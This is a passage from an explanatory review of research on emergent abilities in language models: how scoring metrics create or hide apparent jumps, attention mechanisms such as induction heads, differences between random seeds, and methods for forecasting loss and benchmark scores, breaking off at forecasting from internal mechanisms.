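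Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used a metric that avoids this problem. They divided the probability a model gave to the correct option by the total probability it gave to all the options, and scored how far the result was from 1. They tested 56 models. Performance on questions in Persian, where accuracy had jumped, now improved smoothly. Performance on arithmetic and on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions with four options each, still improved sharply past a certain amount of training compute.

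Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty and found two opposite trends in the flat stretch before the jump. As the models got larger, they got better and then worse at easy questions, but worse and then better at hard ones. These trends roughly cancelled out until the models started improving on easy questions again. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of only 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the one that would have been correct without the "doesn't". So the models were changing well before their average score moved, but not in the steady way that p^L requires.

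The arithmetic result seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who found smooth progress, but the two teams tested different models on different tasks. A model could improve gradually at choosing the correct sum from several options and abruptly at writing it out digit by digit, or the reverse. The claim that "arithmetic is emergent" can therefore be tested only if it specifies a task, a metric and a set of models.

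Hu and colleagues found a different kind of exception. If loss falls as a power of model size N, then the score p^L has the form e^(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants, and plotting log(−log score) against log N gives a straight line. They proved that if a task has several steps that improve at different rates, the hardest step increasingly holds back the overall score, so improvement slows relative to this line. Improvement instead accelerated relative to the line on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. The other three tasks were too hard for the smallest models, so their curves were incomplete. The evidence is limited because each task had only 20 questions and no model exceeded 2.4 billion parameters, but scoring several steps together cannot explain this kind of acceleration.

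Abrupt changes also occur in experiments that control the training data. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. As they increased the model's size or the share of biographies, the model's knowledge of them appeared abruptly, even when measured by loss. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that within single training runs, even the probability of the correct token jumped between one saved version of a model and the next. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds split into separate groups of successes and failures, even under continuous metrics.

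Sun and Wang, by contrast, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They analysed public results for 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and for 4,569 models on the other six, which were harder. But the models differed in training data and design as well as size. If each family's scores jumped at a different model size, the average over thousands of models would still rise gradually, so the result doesn't rule out jumps in particular families.

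### Thresholds in loss

A model's size doesn't reliably show how much it has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. Du and colleagues therefore compared abilities with pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the results for all three sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed about as well as a large one trained for less time if both had the same loss.

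On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to rise. These were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. Du and colleagues summarise the pattern as follows:

score above chance = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

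Here η is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as loss falls. They use this pattern to define emergence in terms of loss. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on model size, so a threshold in loss would appear as a threshold in size, which is what earlier researchers had observed.

To check whether scoring caused the threshold, Du and colleagues examined MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. On both metrics, real improvement over guessing began at the same threshold. Scores on RACE, a reading test, rose smoothly even though it also uses multiple-choice exam questions and similar prompts, so the format alone cannot have caused the threshold on MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to difficulty, because RACE gives the model the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires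 it to know the subject.

Beyond the threshold, their scores climbed gradually as loss continued to fall, rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mix of text and their tokenizer, so it can't be carried over to other models. They did not test the mathematics problems with a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring may explain part of the threshold there.

### A smooth curve found afterwards

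Schaeffer and colleagues write that a researcher can choose one metric to create an emergent ability and another to remove it. They recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and large tests for anyone who prefers pass/fail scores. But someone still has to find a continuous metric that removes the jump. After a jump, it is fairly easy to find some measure that was improving all along. Such a measure shows that there was a warning sign, but not that anyone would have known to look for it or how to read it.

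Wei makes this objection from experience. The 2022 paper on emergent abilities had already shown that small models' loss on the correct answers was improving while their accuracy stayed near chance, but Wei and colleagues could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise. That would require forecasting a larger model's loss and knowing how loss translates into correct answers on that task. Hu and colleagues made similar predictions for a few tasks and slightly larger models, but could not do so for the tasks on which improvement accelerated.

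The formula p^L is easy to apply to the sum of two numbers, because the parts of the answer are obvious and one can measure accuracy on each. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, observes that for many real tasks nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler parts with predictable success rates, especially before any person or model has solved them. A forecaster might therefore predict a future model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will be able to do.

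### Which score matters to a user

The same blog post compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once the jumps are nearly high enough. Height is the better measure for a coach because it shows progress early, but only clearing the hurdle counts in a race.

Wei applies this to arithmetic. Someone who asks a model for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. Many of the tasks people give agents also require exact answers. If an agent paying a bill gets one digit of the account number wrong, the money goes to the wrong place, so a score of 90% for correct digits would be misleading. EmailBench's critical checks reflect this. The problem is greater in tasks with many actions, because an error at one step can ruin the steps after it.

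In Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, Koyejo and Miranda argue for more partial credit. Their case is reasonable for some tasks, such as writing a summary that is excellent except for one factual error, or a translation that is good except for one awkward phrase. An agent that suggests 50 emails to delete and is wrong about two still saves some work for a user who checks the list. If the agent deletes the emails itself, the same two errors may be unacceptable, so the right metric depends partly on what the user lets the agent do with its answer. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that measured whether people's own judgements of quality have such thresholds.

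For a user who needs the whole answer to be right, a jump caused by scoring is still a real change in how useful the model is. By the formula, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right from about 11% to about 90%. The few remaining token errors still matter, because they make about one answer in ten wrong.

### Which jumps the scoring explains

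*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. The case for a scoring effect is strongest when the answer is several tokens long, only a perfect answer counts, and smaller models already had some success. Long sums in GPT-3 and naming films from emoji both fit this description. The improvement on Persian questions also looks smooth once the metric takes the model's probabilities into account. The evidence on the LaMDA tasks depends too much on how one reads the Brier score to decide either way.

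Scoring does not explain the bend in loss on phonetic spelling, the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval, or the jumps in the probability of a single token during training. In these cases the continuous measure also changes abruptly, or starts to improve only after a certain point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends further checks before calling an ability emergent: separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, removing the worked examples, and looking inside the network for measures that start to move before the visible jump. The last check matters most for jumps that scoring does not explain, because a better metric can show that something changed abruptly but not what changed.

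## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

Some abilities appear abruptly even when measured with a continuous metric. In several cases, researchers have traced the change to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Whether and when the change happens depends on the random seed, so models that differ only in their seed can end up with different abilities.

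### Attention

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and a series of layers updates these lists. Each layer usually contains several attention heads and a feedforward network. The feedforward network processes each token separately, so only the attention heads can bring in information from other tokens.

For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current token's list. The weights for a whole text form the head's attention pattern. Early in training, most heads spread their weight almost evenly. Later, some put nearly all their weight on a few tokens, a pattern researchers call sparse attention.

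### The induction head

One well-understood mechanism uses two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the token after it, so the list of numbers for "sat" records that "cat" came before it. When the model processes the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer puts most of its weight on "sat", the token that followed "cat" last time, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The same steps then produce "on the mat". This works even for random tokens that the model has never seen together, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

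In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with only one layer, which can't combine attention heads from different layers, showed neither this growth nor induction heads.

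Two further experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use information about the preceding token, one-layer models also learned from context. When they removed induction heads from small models without feedforward networks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning from worked examples to a different set of heads. Induction heads may therefore explain repetition better than they explain translating a word after seeing a few English and French pairs.

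The new mechanism also caused new errors. When tested on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Why the change is abrupt

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) explains why an ability can appear suddenly, using a simplified model whose answer depends on one token in a long sequence. The model has to learn which token to attend to and how to use it. At first it attends equally to every token, so the relevant one contributes very little to its output, and the model is slow to learn how to use it. Until it has partly learned this, attending more to that token barely reduces the loss, so its attention hardly changes either. Once both start to improve, each speeds up the other, and the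 loss drops steeply.

In this simplified model, the plateau before the drop grew almost in proportion to sequence length. Repeating the relevant token within the sequence shortened the plateau almost in proportion to the number of repetitions. An ordinary two-layer transformer behaved similarly, although doubling the sequence lengthened its plateau by only about 74%. The exact relationship depends on the task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length.

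### Bringing an ability forward

Baherwani and colleagues looked for such changes in Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The seeds changed both the starting parameters and how the training text was divided into batches. Most of these runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

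Each test consisted of one prompt and one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt contained a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last token, which the model had to supply. In other tests, the model had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or name Mary rather than John as the recipient in a sentence about both. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as emerged if the fully trained model gave the correct token the highest probability. They estimated the point of emergence, the first training step at which the model did this, as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

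All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the sequence, but some smaller models never did. The ability emerged at different points for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models.

The probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, also jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of training, so the rise took less than 1% of training. The checkpoints can't show whether it was gradual within that interval.

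To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the point of emergence. They recorded the later checkpoint's attention patterns on the prompt. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern with the later one and leaving all the parameters unchanged. They repeated this for each head, selected the 16 that raised the probability of the correct token most, and replaced their patterns together. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could already use the relevant information, but it attended to the wrong tokens.

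In the copying test, two of these heads spread their attention nearly evenly before the change. Afterwards, one had the pattern of a previous-token head and the other that of a copying head. In the test with John and Mary, one head put a lot of weight on "John" before the change and moved most of it to "Mary" afterwards.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the attention patterns changed the answer. But the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the effect, and the ability emerged at different points for different copying prompts. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Copying therefore seems to rely on partly shared mechanisms rather than a single one. It is not yet known whether this is also true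 of larger models, or of abilities that take more than one token to show.

### Context length and sparsity

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on two artificial tasks whose ideal pattern they knew. In the parity task, the model reads a row of random bits and produces a new row. Each new bit depends on a fixed set of the original bits, such as the second, seventh and eleventh, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to learn these sets from examples. When the rows had 16 bits and each new bit depended on three original ones, the loss fell in steps as the model learned the set for one new bit after another.

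Difficulty depended on both the length of the row and the size of the sets. With 8 bits, models learned sets of any size. With 16, sets of about half the bits were the hardest. With 32, models almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless each new bit depended on just one old bit or on all of them. One likely reason is the number of possible sets. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. Sparsity alone doesn't make a pattern hard to learn, since very sparse patterns were easier than intermediate ones.

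The other task used cellular automata, in which each cell of a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. This dependence is equally simple at any row length. Loss fell smoothly with short rows. With longer rows it stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, and with 512 cells it did not improve within 10,000 steps. When the researchers increased the attention on the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length.

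Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so with more heads, it is more likely that one will find it. This could help explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier. But in both tasks the relevant tokens are always in the same positions, whereas an induction head has to find them by their content.

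### Success and failure across seeds

Zhao and colleagues measured the role of chance by training small transformers of several sizes, 200 of each size to add numbers and 250 of each size to count. Models of the same size and task differed only in their random seeds. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40 digits. All the smallest models failed. Once models had at least three layers, or at least two heads per layer, a separate group of successful runs appeared. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size.

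Researchers usually train only one model of each size, which can make such a gradual change look abrupt. In the invented example below, a failed run scores 0% and a successful run scores 90%.

| Relative model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score of many runs | One run per size, first series | One run per size, second series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
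| 4 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 90% |
| 8 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 0% |
| 16 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% | 90% |

The chance of success rises steadily, but the first series jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 4 and 8. With these chances, about 55% of series would contain a single clean jump, though not always at the same size. Nearly all the others would fall back at least once, as the second series does. A jump in a single series can therefore occur at a size well above the smallest one at which a model can learn the task.

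Zhao and colleagues still found the groups of successes and failures when they measured the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token, so exact-match grading did not create those groups.

Repeating the experiment with large language models would have cost too much, so the researchers partly retrained existing ones. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random numbers. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0% on the test. At 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better, a level that all the larger models reached at 10%. Loss on the MMLU test also split into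 groups, but training loss did not.

Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a model near 0% has failed to give answers in the required format. The split mostly reflects whether models relearned the format, and is weaker evidence of how well they know the subjects. The models also kept nearly all of their original parameters, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a full training run would fail.

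In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fit two rules. The first rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the second moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of 80 six-layer models, most scored 100% on such sentences, but some scored 0% because they had learned the second rule. Both rules give perfect results on sentences like those in training, so a test that resembles the training data would miss a difference that could matter a great deal to users.

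### How much depends on chance

Average scores vary much less between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar average accuracy across the seeds of each Pythia size, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss spiked during training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of benchmarks. But models with similar averages can give different answers. On two science benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues found agreement between seeds of only about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers.

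Induction heads also form at a fairly predictable time. Aoyama and colleagues fitted this formula to their training runs:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of parameter updates before induction heads begin to form, B is the number of text sequences used in each update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling C reduces U by about 35%. The results differed little across three seeds. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger Pythia models learn to copy earlier. One possible explanation is that induction heads form at about the same time in models of all sizes, but some prompts need additional heads or more precise attention.

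All ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters also learned early to match a verb to its subject, as in "the key to the cabinet is". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that none of the models got 2% of test pairs right by step 512, but their median score was 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000. Chance seems to matter most for abilities that models of a given size can only just learn. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once, so for those abilities a new model may show just one of several results that training could have produced, like a single cell in the right-hand columns of the table.

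### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If models learn abilities abruptly, it may seem strange that their total loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this by supposing that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the share of tokens on which the k-th skill helps follows a power law:

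p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is a constant. Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it. After a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove depends on the combined share of the skills it lacks:

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

L_n is the current loss, and L_∞ is the loss of a model with every skill. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this gives a scaling law like the one for model size. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in Pythia. At that rate, doubling the number of skills removes less than 6% of the remaining loss, L_n − L_∞, so a single rare skill would make no visible difference to the total loss.

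They demonstrated the idea with 500 artificial subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated this with 64 subtasks in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, and found that the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as drawn out as the typical fall on one subtask. Both experiments used tasks built from separate skills, so they show that the explanation is possible, but not that it is true of language.

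The evidence from real text is less clear. In the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because predicting most tokens takes several skills. They acknowledge that the underlying learning may instead be gradual, and that some of the sharp drops may be noise because they had only one run per size.

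In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for jumps without choosing the skills in advance. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the tokens on which loss changed at similar times. This separated the digit positions. When they also split each change in loss by the direction the parameters had moved, they found a separate group for carrying a digit. The method also found interpretable groups in English text. These results support the idea that a smooth total loss can hide many jumps, but they don't show that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

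The quantization model also assumes that skills are independent and that language models learn them in an order set by how often each is useful. Minniti and colleagues add that a skill becomes easier to learn once a language model has learned others that the skill builds on. The differences between seeds suggest that any such order holds only on average.

### Changes before and after the jump

A model's internal mechanism can keep changing after its score has settled. Yao and colleagues followed subject–verb agreement in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Early in training, two attention heads carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, but a different head later took over. By the end, that head and 18 neurons (units in the feedforward networks) were responsible for most of the model's agreement behaviour. Accuracy meanwhile fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, and the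 remaining errors involved sentences in which another noun differed in number from the subject, such as "the key to the cabinets". A model can also partly lose a mechanism. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), the strongest induction head in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 soon after it formed, but only 0.36 after 67 billion tokens.

Internal changes can also come before visible improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which attention patterns that track grammar formed before accuracy on a grammar test improved. In the Pythia models, the previous-token head was well developed at a checkpoint with almost no sign of an induction head, which had formed by the next checkpoint. Such early signs might help researchers forecast an ability, if they know which mechanism it will need.

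## Can new abilities be predicted before they appear?

Developers can predict a larger model's loss before training it more easily than they can predict its score on a known task. Researchers have predicted some scores in advance, mostly for models only slightly larger than those they had already trained. They have no method for predicting abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Forecasting loss

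The scaling law for model size holds the training data fixed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a common version that covers both:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small models. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the loss above E falls as a power of compute. For example, if a and b were both 0.3, ten times the compute would reduce the loss above E by about 29%.

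Loss is easier to forecast than a task score, partly because it is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so an abrupt gain in one skill barely changes it. Loss also changes with every small shift in the probability of the correct token, whereas many task scores change only when the model's answer changes.

Even so, the law appears only when researchers train the small models well. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training update. They could not find a usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were especially sensitive to these settings, with 7.9% of random combinations coming close to the best achievable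 loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They still advise caution about extrapolating, because small errors in the fit grow the further the law is extrapolated.

A scaling law predicts loss for a given amount of compute and data and a given way of training, but not when a developer will train such a model. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, calculated from OpenAI's loss figures that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated how much loss would fall over the rest of the year. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years, compared with about five months at the later rate.

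In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on compute it had not been using. If so, the scaling law relating compute to loss need not have changed. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. To test it, outsiders would need to know how much compute and data went into each model.

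### Why scores are harder to forecast

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss leaves its benchmark score uncertain. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The loss on a question's right option depends only on the probability the model gives that option, but the answer counts as correct only if that probability is higher than the probability of every wrong option.

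Suppose three models answer a question with four options. The figures are invented, and each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because it could also have continued with other text.

| Model | Probability of the right option | Loss on the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Right option's share of the four | Marked correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | 50% | Yes |
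| Medium | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 | 40% | No |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 50% | Yes |

The probability of the right option doubles at each step, so the loss falls by the same amount each time, and a forecaster could easily have extended the trend from the first two models to the third. But the models' answers go from right to wrong and back to right. If the large model had put 0.45 on one wrong option, it would have failed too, with the same loss on the right option.

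Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on individual questions from ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by calculating how closely each model family's results followed training compute. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right option was above 0.75. When they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, as in the fifth column of the table, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Accuracy followed compute even less closely. The Brier score followed compute no more closely than the right option's share of the total probability did, because it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore remove a sudden jump without making the score predictable.

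These fluctuations do not cancel out over a large test. If a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, the effect on its score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, though they did not attempt this. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, a pattern that a forecaster could use. However, models that gave the right option the same probability differed by orders of magnitude in the probability they gave the wrong ones.

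This explanation does not apply to tasks in which the model writes its own answer, but performance on those tasks is often hard to forecast too. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

### Extending rare successes

If a small model occasionally succeeds at a task, researchers can measure how often and extend the trend to larger models. Hu and colleagues did this with PassUntil, a method that samples answers until one or two pass. They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would perform.

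Hu and colleagues tried fitting a single curve to the average success rate on the whole test. They also tried fitting a separate curve to each question, because easy questions may reach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, based on how loss related to success rate on easier questions.

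| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual value. On the emoji task, though, fitting each question separately gave a forecast 19% too high, which was worse than the simpler method. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale, since the target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about two and a half times the compute. OpenAI had earlier reported forecasting some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. As Hu and colleagues note, the company did not disclose its method, and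 it acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

The method did not extend to the five tasks on which improvement accelerated. Hu and colleagues could fit curves to those results afterwards, but they did not predict them. They suggest that a network may contain several circuits that can solve the same task, and that the most successful one determines the score. Imagine a circuit that relies on memorised cases and improves slowly, and another that applies a general rule, starts out worse and improves quickly. In their formula, each circuit succeeds at a rate of e^(−cN^(−α)). Let c be 6 and α be 0.2 for the memorising circuit, and 20 and 0.8 for the general one:

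| Relative model size | Memorising circuit | General circuit | Score, from the better circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | almost 0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 60.5% | 60.5% |

A forecaster with results for only the two smallest models would predict a score of about 9% at size 100, but the true score would be about 60%. Sampling more answers from the small models would not correct the prediction unless the forecaster could tell which circuit had produced each success. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial because they showed only that such curves fit the data and did not look for the circuits.

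### Training a small model on the task

Sampling doesn't help on a multiple-choice test where a small model is only guessing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues instead train small models on the task itself. Fine-tuning lets weaker models, which have a higher pretraining loss, do better than chance. Using more fine-tuning examples shifts the point of emergence to still weaker models.

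Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many models on different amounts of data. For each amount, they described performance with a line that stays flat at chance until pretraining loss falls below a threshold, then climbs. They fitted a formula, which they call an emergence law, to how the threshold shifts with the amount of data. Suppose models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples begin to succeed at a loss of 2.4, those on 1,000 at 2.3, and those on 100 at 2.2. Extending the pattern to ten examples gives 2.1 as the forecast loss at which a model could do the task from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. A developer can then use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

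In the best cases, this method predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. It needs a set of training examples for the task and assumes that the pattern still holds with only the few examples that fit in a prompt.

### Measuring a model on an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the solution so far. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this ability in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model an expert's written solution and record the model's predictions at each token. From these they calculate ten statistics, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the predictions were. They average each statistic in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where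 the model was uncertain. This produces 80 proxy metrics from a single pass through the solution.

The researchers first tested whether a combination of proxy metrics could rank 18 existing reasoning models on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. On benchmarks not used to choose how to combine the metrics, the forecast ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real one. The correlation was 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.54 for the best single metric, so the useful information was spread over several metrics. Strong open models, rather than people, wrote the expert solutions, and the researchers kept those that ended in wrong answers.

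That test compared models that already existed. In another, Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints to forecast accuracy later in the same training run, after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of earlier methods. They forecast much further ahead than PassUntil did, but within a single run, where the model's size and design stay the same. Their method also needs existing solutions to the problems, written by a person or another model.

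### What the best models achieve with a given amount of compute

Developers can also learn from models that other people have trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models to estimate what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark, they estimated a capability boundary, a score that about 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed. The boundary is an S-shaped curve that rises with the logarithm of compute and then levels off. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, the boundary was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

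Zhang and colleagues tested whether such curves last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curve for mathematics kept rising over time, so newer models scored above the earlier curve at the same compute. Better training after pretraining is a likely reason, since base models scored far below the curve on mathematics but close to it on tests of knowledge.

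These results are limited evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both covered. They tested whether the curve was still valid, not whether it extended further. Using one fixed boundary per benchmark, regardless of compute, gave an average calibration error of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% for the curves.

A change in how developers train models can make any forecast based on older models unreliable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to judge models from their transcripts on problems that had become easy. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used the results to predict how well models released in the next six months would do on harder problems. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was about a fifth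 of what it would have been if they had assumed that new models were only as good as the average older one. When they repeated the exercise for early 2025, however, the method underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked in a way that nothing in the earlier transcripts resembled.

### An alarm from inside the network

A forecaster can watch for a mechanism that an ability needs instead of extrapolating a score. Howe (2026) tried this with induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. An induction head relies on a previous-token head, so the appearance of a previous-token head might give early warning of an induction head.

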